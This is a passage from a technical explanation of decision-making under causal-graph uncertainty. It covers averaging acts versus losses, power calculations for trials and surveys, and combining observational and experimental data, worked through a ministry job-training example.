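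Choosing the act with the lowest average loss across the graphs is also different from averaging the best acts under each graph. Kaptein's theory uses the first method, but the simulations use the second, weighting each act by its graph's probability. The two agree when the loss is quadratic. For example, if the loss is ½(E − *a*)² + λ*a*², where E is the effect of X on Y and λ sets the penalty for acting, both methods give *a* = *p*E/(1 + 2λ), where *p* is the probability that X causes Y.

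Averaging the acts and averaging the losses give the ministry different answers. With a probability of 0.6 and a cost of 0.12, averaging the acts means training 60% of the workers, for an expected gain of 0.036 per worker. Averaging the losses means training everybody, for an expected gain of 0.06. Kaptein gives an example in which averaging the acts fails badly. Two graphs imply effects of opposite signs, and any act that is too weak incurs a large penalty. The average of the two best acts is close to zero, so it incurs the penalty under both graphs. An analyst who averaged the losses would choose a strong act, because it avoids the penalty under both graphs.

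Kaptein ran 6,400 simulations with samples of 10 to 500 observations. X caused Y in about half of them and Y caused X in the rest. The relationships were either curved or had errors whose spread depended on the cause, so the data held some information about direction. Two methods estimated the probability of X → Y as the share of 100 bootstrap resamples that favoured it. The additive noise method prefers the direction in which the residuals depend less on the supposed cause, while the regression method also considers how well a quadratic curve fits. The table shows how much lower the average loss was with averaging:

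| Simulations | Additive noise method | Regression method |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.144 | 0.062 |
| Large effect | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| Small effect | 0.137 | 0.023 |
| Low cost of acting (λ = 0.1) | 0.186 | 0.083 |
| High cost of acting (λ = 0.9) | 0.103 | 0.041 |

The gains also shrank as the samples grew and the estimated probabilities moved towards 0 or 1. All of this fits the theory, but the sizes of the gains are hard to interpret because the loss that Kaptein reports using counts the cost of acting twice. The best act is already smaller because of the cost, and the loss measures the distance from that act and then adds the cost again. This favours smaller acts, and averaging always gives a smaller act than picking X → Y.

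Suppose X → Y is true, the best act is 1, λ is 0.9, and the analyst knows the effect exactly and gives X → Y a probability of 0.8. An analyst who picks the most probable graph chooses 1 and has a loss of 0.90, while one who averages over the graphs chooses 0.8 and has a loss of 0.60. Averaging gives the lower loss even though the other analyst had the right graph and chose the best act, so some of the reported gain probably comes from the way acts are scored.

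Kaptein acknowledges that bootstrap shares are only a proxy for the graphs' probabilities, and that poor estimates can make averaging worse than picking one graph. Neither method would help with the running example, where the data are linear and normal.

### Choosing between a survey and a trial

A randomised trial can measure the effect of training without anyone having to settle the graph. Suppose the ministry sets training one standard deviation higher in one group than in the other, and the standard deviation of earnings within each group is 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people it needs in each group is:

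2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

A trial needs about 175 people per group to tell 0.30 from 0, but about 1,570 to tell 0.30 from 0.20, because the difference is a third as large and the number needed is inversely proportional to its square. The trial that would settle the economist's dispute with her colleague is therefore much too small to settle her dispute with the third analyst.

A survey can settle the weight with fewer workers than the trial. In the running example, skill leaves a standard deviation of 0.8 in earnings unexplained, so the standard error of the weight is about 0.8 divided by the square root of the sample size. About 126 workers would be enough to tell 0.6 from 0.4 with the same power, compared with 3,140 in the trial. The survey needs fewer because it measures the disputed weight directly, without the effect of training on skill, which halves the difference between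 the weights in the trial.

As with any dispute about a weight, the survey is enough only if the analysts agree on the arrows and there are no hidden common causes. It also has to take place in the region where the scheme will run.

The ministry doesn't have to wait for a statistically significant result before it acts. Suppose again that the chain has a probability of 0.6 and the fork 0.4, and that the scheme costs 0.12. The expected net gain is 0.06 without a trial and would be 0.108 with perfect knowledge. A trial with 175 people per group would raise it to 0.085 if the ministry funded the scheme only when the result was significant, which requires an estimated effect above 0.21. The expected gain would be 0.097 if the ministry instead combined the result with its prior probabilities and funded the scheme at any estimate above about 0.12 (which matches the cost only by coincidence). Requiring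 significance captures only about half the value of knowing the truth, because a threshold strict enough to make funding a useless scheme unlikely also leads the ministry to reject a useful one 20% of the time.

Whether the trial is worth running depends on how many people the scheme will serve. An extra 0.037 standard deviations of earnings per worker adds up to 370 in a scheme with 10,000 places, but less than 4 in a scheme with 100.

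### Which intervention separates two graphs

Markov equivalent graphs join the same pairs of variables, so two different ones must disagree about the direction of at least one arrow. Suppose an arrow runs from A to B in one graph and from B to A in the other. Researchers can set A at random and measure B. If the first graph is right, B will change unless the effects along different paths cancel out. If the second is right, B can't change, because a path from A to B would complete a loop, which these graphs don't allow.

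The table applies this to the running example. It gives the number of people per group needed to tell the graphs apart, assuming a standard deviation of 1 for every outcome:

| Set at random | Measure | Chain or fork? | Fork or reverse chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Skill | 63 | Impossible |
| Training | Earnings | 175 | Impossible |
| Skill | Training | 63 | Impossible |
| Skill | Earnings | Impossible | 44 |
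| Earnings | Skill | Impossible | 44 |

To decide between the chain and the fork, the ministry should randomise training and measure skill. Measuring skill requires about a third as many people as measuring earnings, and the results may arrive years earlier. The economist and her colleague already agree that each unit of skill raises earnings by 0.60, so an increase of 0.5 in skill would imply an increase of 0.30 in earnings. The third analyst would still want earnings to be measured.

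Randomising skill and measuring earnings would be a waste of money in this dispute between the chain and the fork, because both predict 0.60. The same experiment is ideal for telling the fork from the reverse chain, but the result could not change the decision about training, since both of those graphs imply that training has no effect on earnings. The experiment would be useful if the ministry were also considering a scheme that raised skill directly.

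### Combining observational and experimental data

Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, ask how researchers should divide a fixed number of observations between a survey and an experiment. They consider two variables with a linear relationship and normal errors of unknown variance. The candidate graphs have an arrow in either direction or no arrow.

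Survey data alone cannot settle the direction, but if both kinds of data grow together, the probability of error shrinks exponentially, roughly in proportion to e^(−*DN*), where *N* is the total number of observations. The rate *D* depends on the share of survey data, η. When the researchers set the cause to a fixed value *y*, it is:

*D* = ½ log [ (η(*w*²*v* + *s*) + (1 − η)(*w*²*y*² + *s*)) / ((*w*²*v* + *s*)^η × *s*^(1 − η)) ]

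Here *w* is the weight, *v* is the usual variance of the cause, and *s* is the variance in the effect that the cause does not explain. For the arrow from training to skill in the chain, *w* is 0.5, *v* is 1 and *s* is 0.75. If everyone in the experiment has training one standard deviation above average, the formula reduces to 0.144 × (1 − η), so the best plan is to spend almost the whole budget on the experiment. Raising training by two standard deviations instead would roughly triple the rate.

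Lungu and colleagues find that survey data can still speed up learning when the intervention is small and the effect is moderately strong. In the running example, this requires setting training within about a third of a standard deviation of its average. Such an intervention barely changes skill, and a survey helps researchers learn about skill levels without the intervention.

If the researchers set the effect instead of the cause, a mixture of survey and experimental data is always best. If the fork is true and they set training, skill does not respond. This counts against the chain, but they would see the same result if training and skill were unrelated, so they also need survey data to show that the two are related. With training set one standard deviation above average, the best mixture is about 53% survey data. The best plan therefore depends on which graph is true, which the researchers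 don't know when they plan the study. A mixture is a sensible compromise, because an experiment alone could fail to identify the fork.

Lungu and colleagues ran simulations that broadly matched the theory, though less closely when the predicted rate was near zero. They also found that it takes much more data to become confident that two variables are unrelated. In that case, the probability of error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, even with experimental data, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many observations.

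The economist and her colleague already have a large survey, so they need to decide how many people to add in an experiment. If they set training one standard deviation above average and measure skill, each person adds an average of 0.144 to the log-odds of the chain if the chain is true, and 0.189 to the log-odds of the fork if the fork is true. Starting from even odds, the average log-odds would reach the equivalent of 99% after about 32 people if the chain is true and 24 if the fork is true.

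These numbers are much smaller than the 63 per group in the table, partly because the model treats the usual average of each variable as known and so needs no control group. A real scheme should still include one, because without it the analysts could mistake a region-wide rise in skill during the course for an effect of training.
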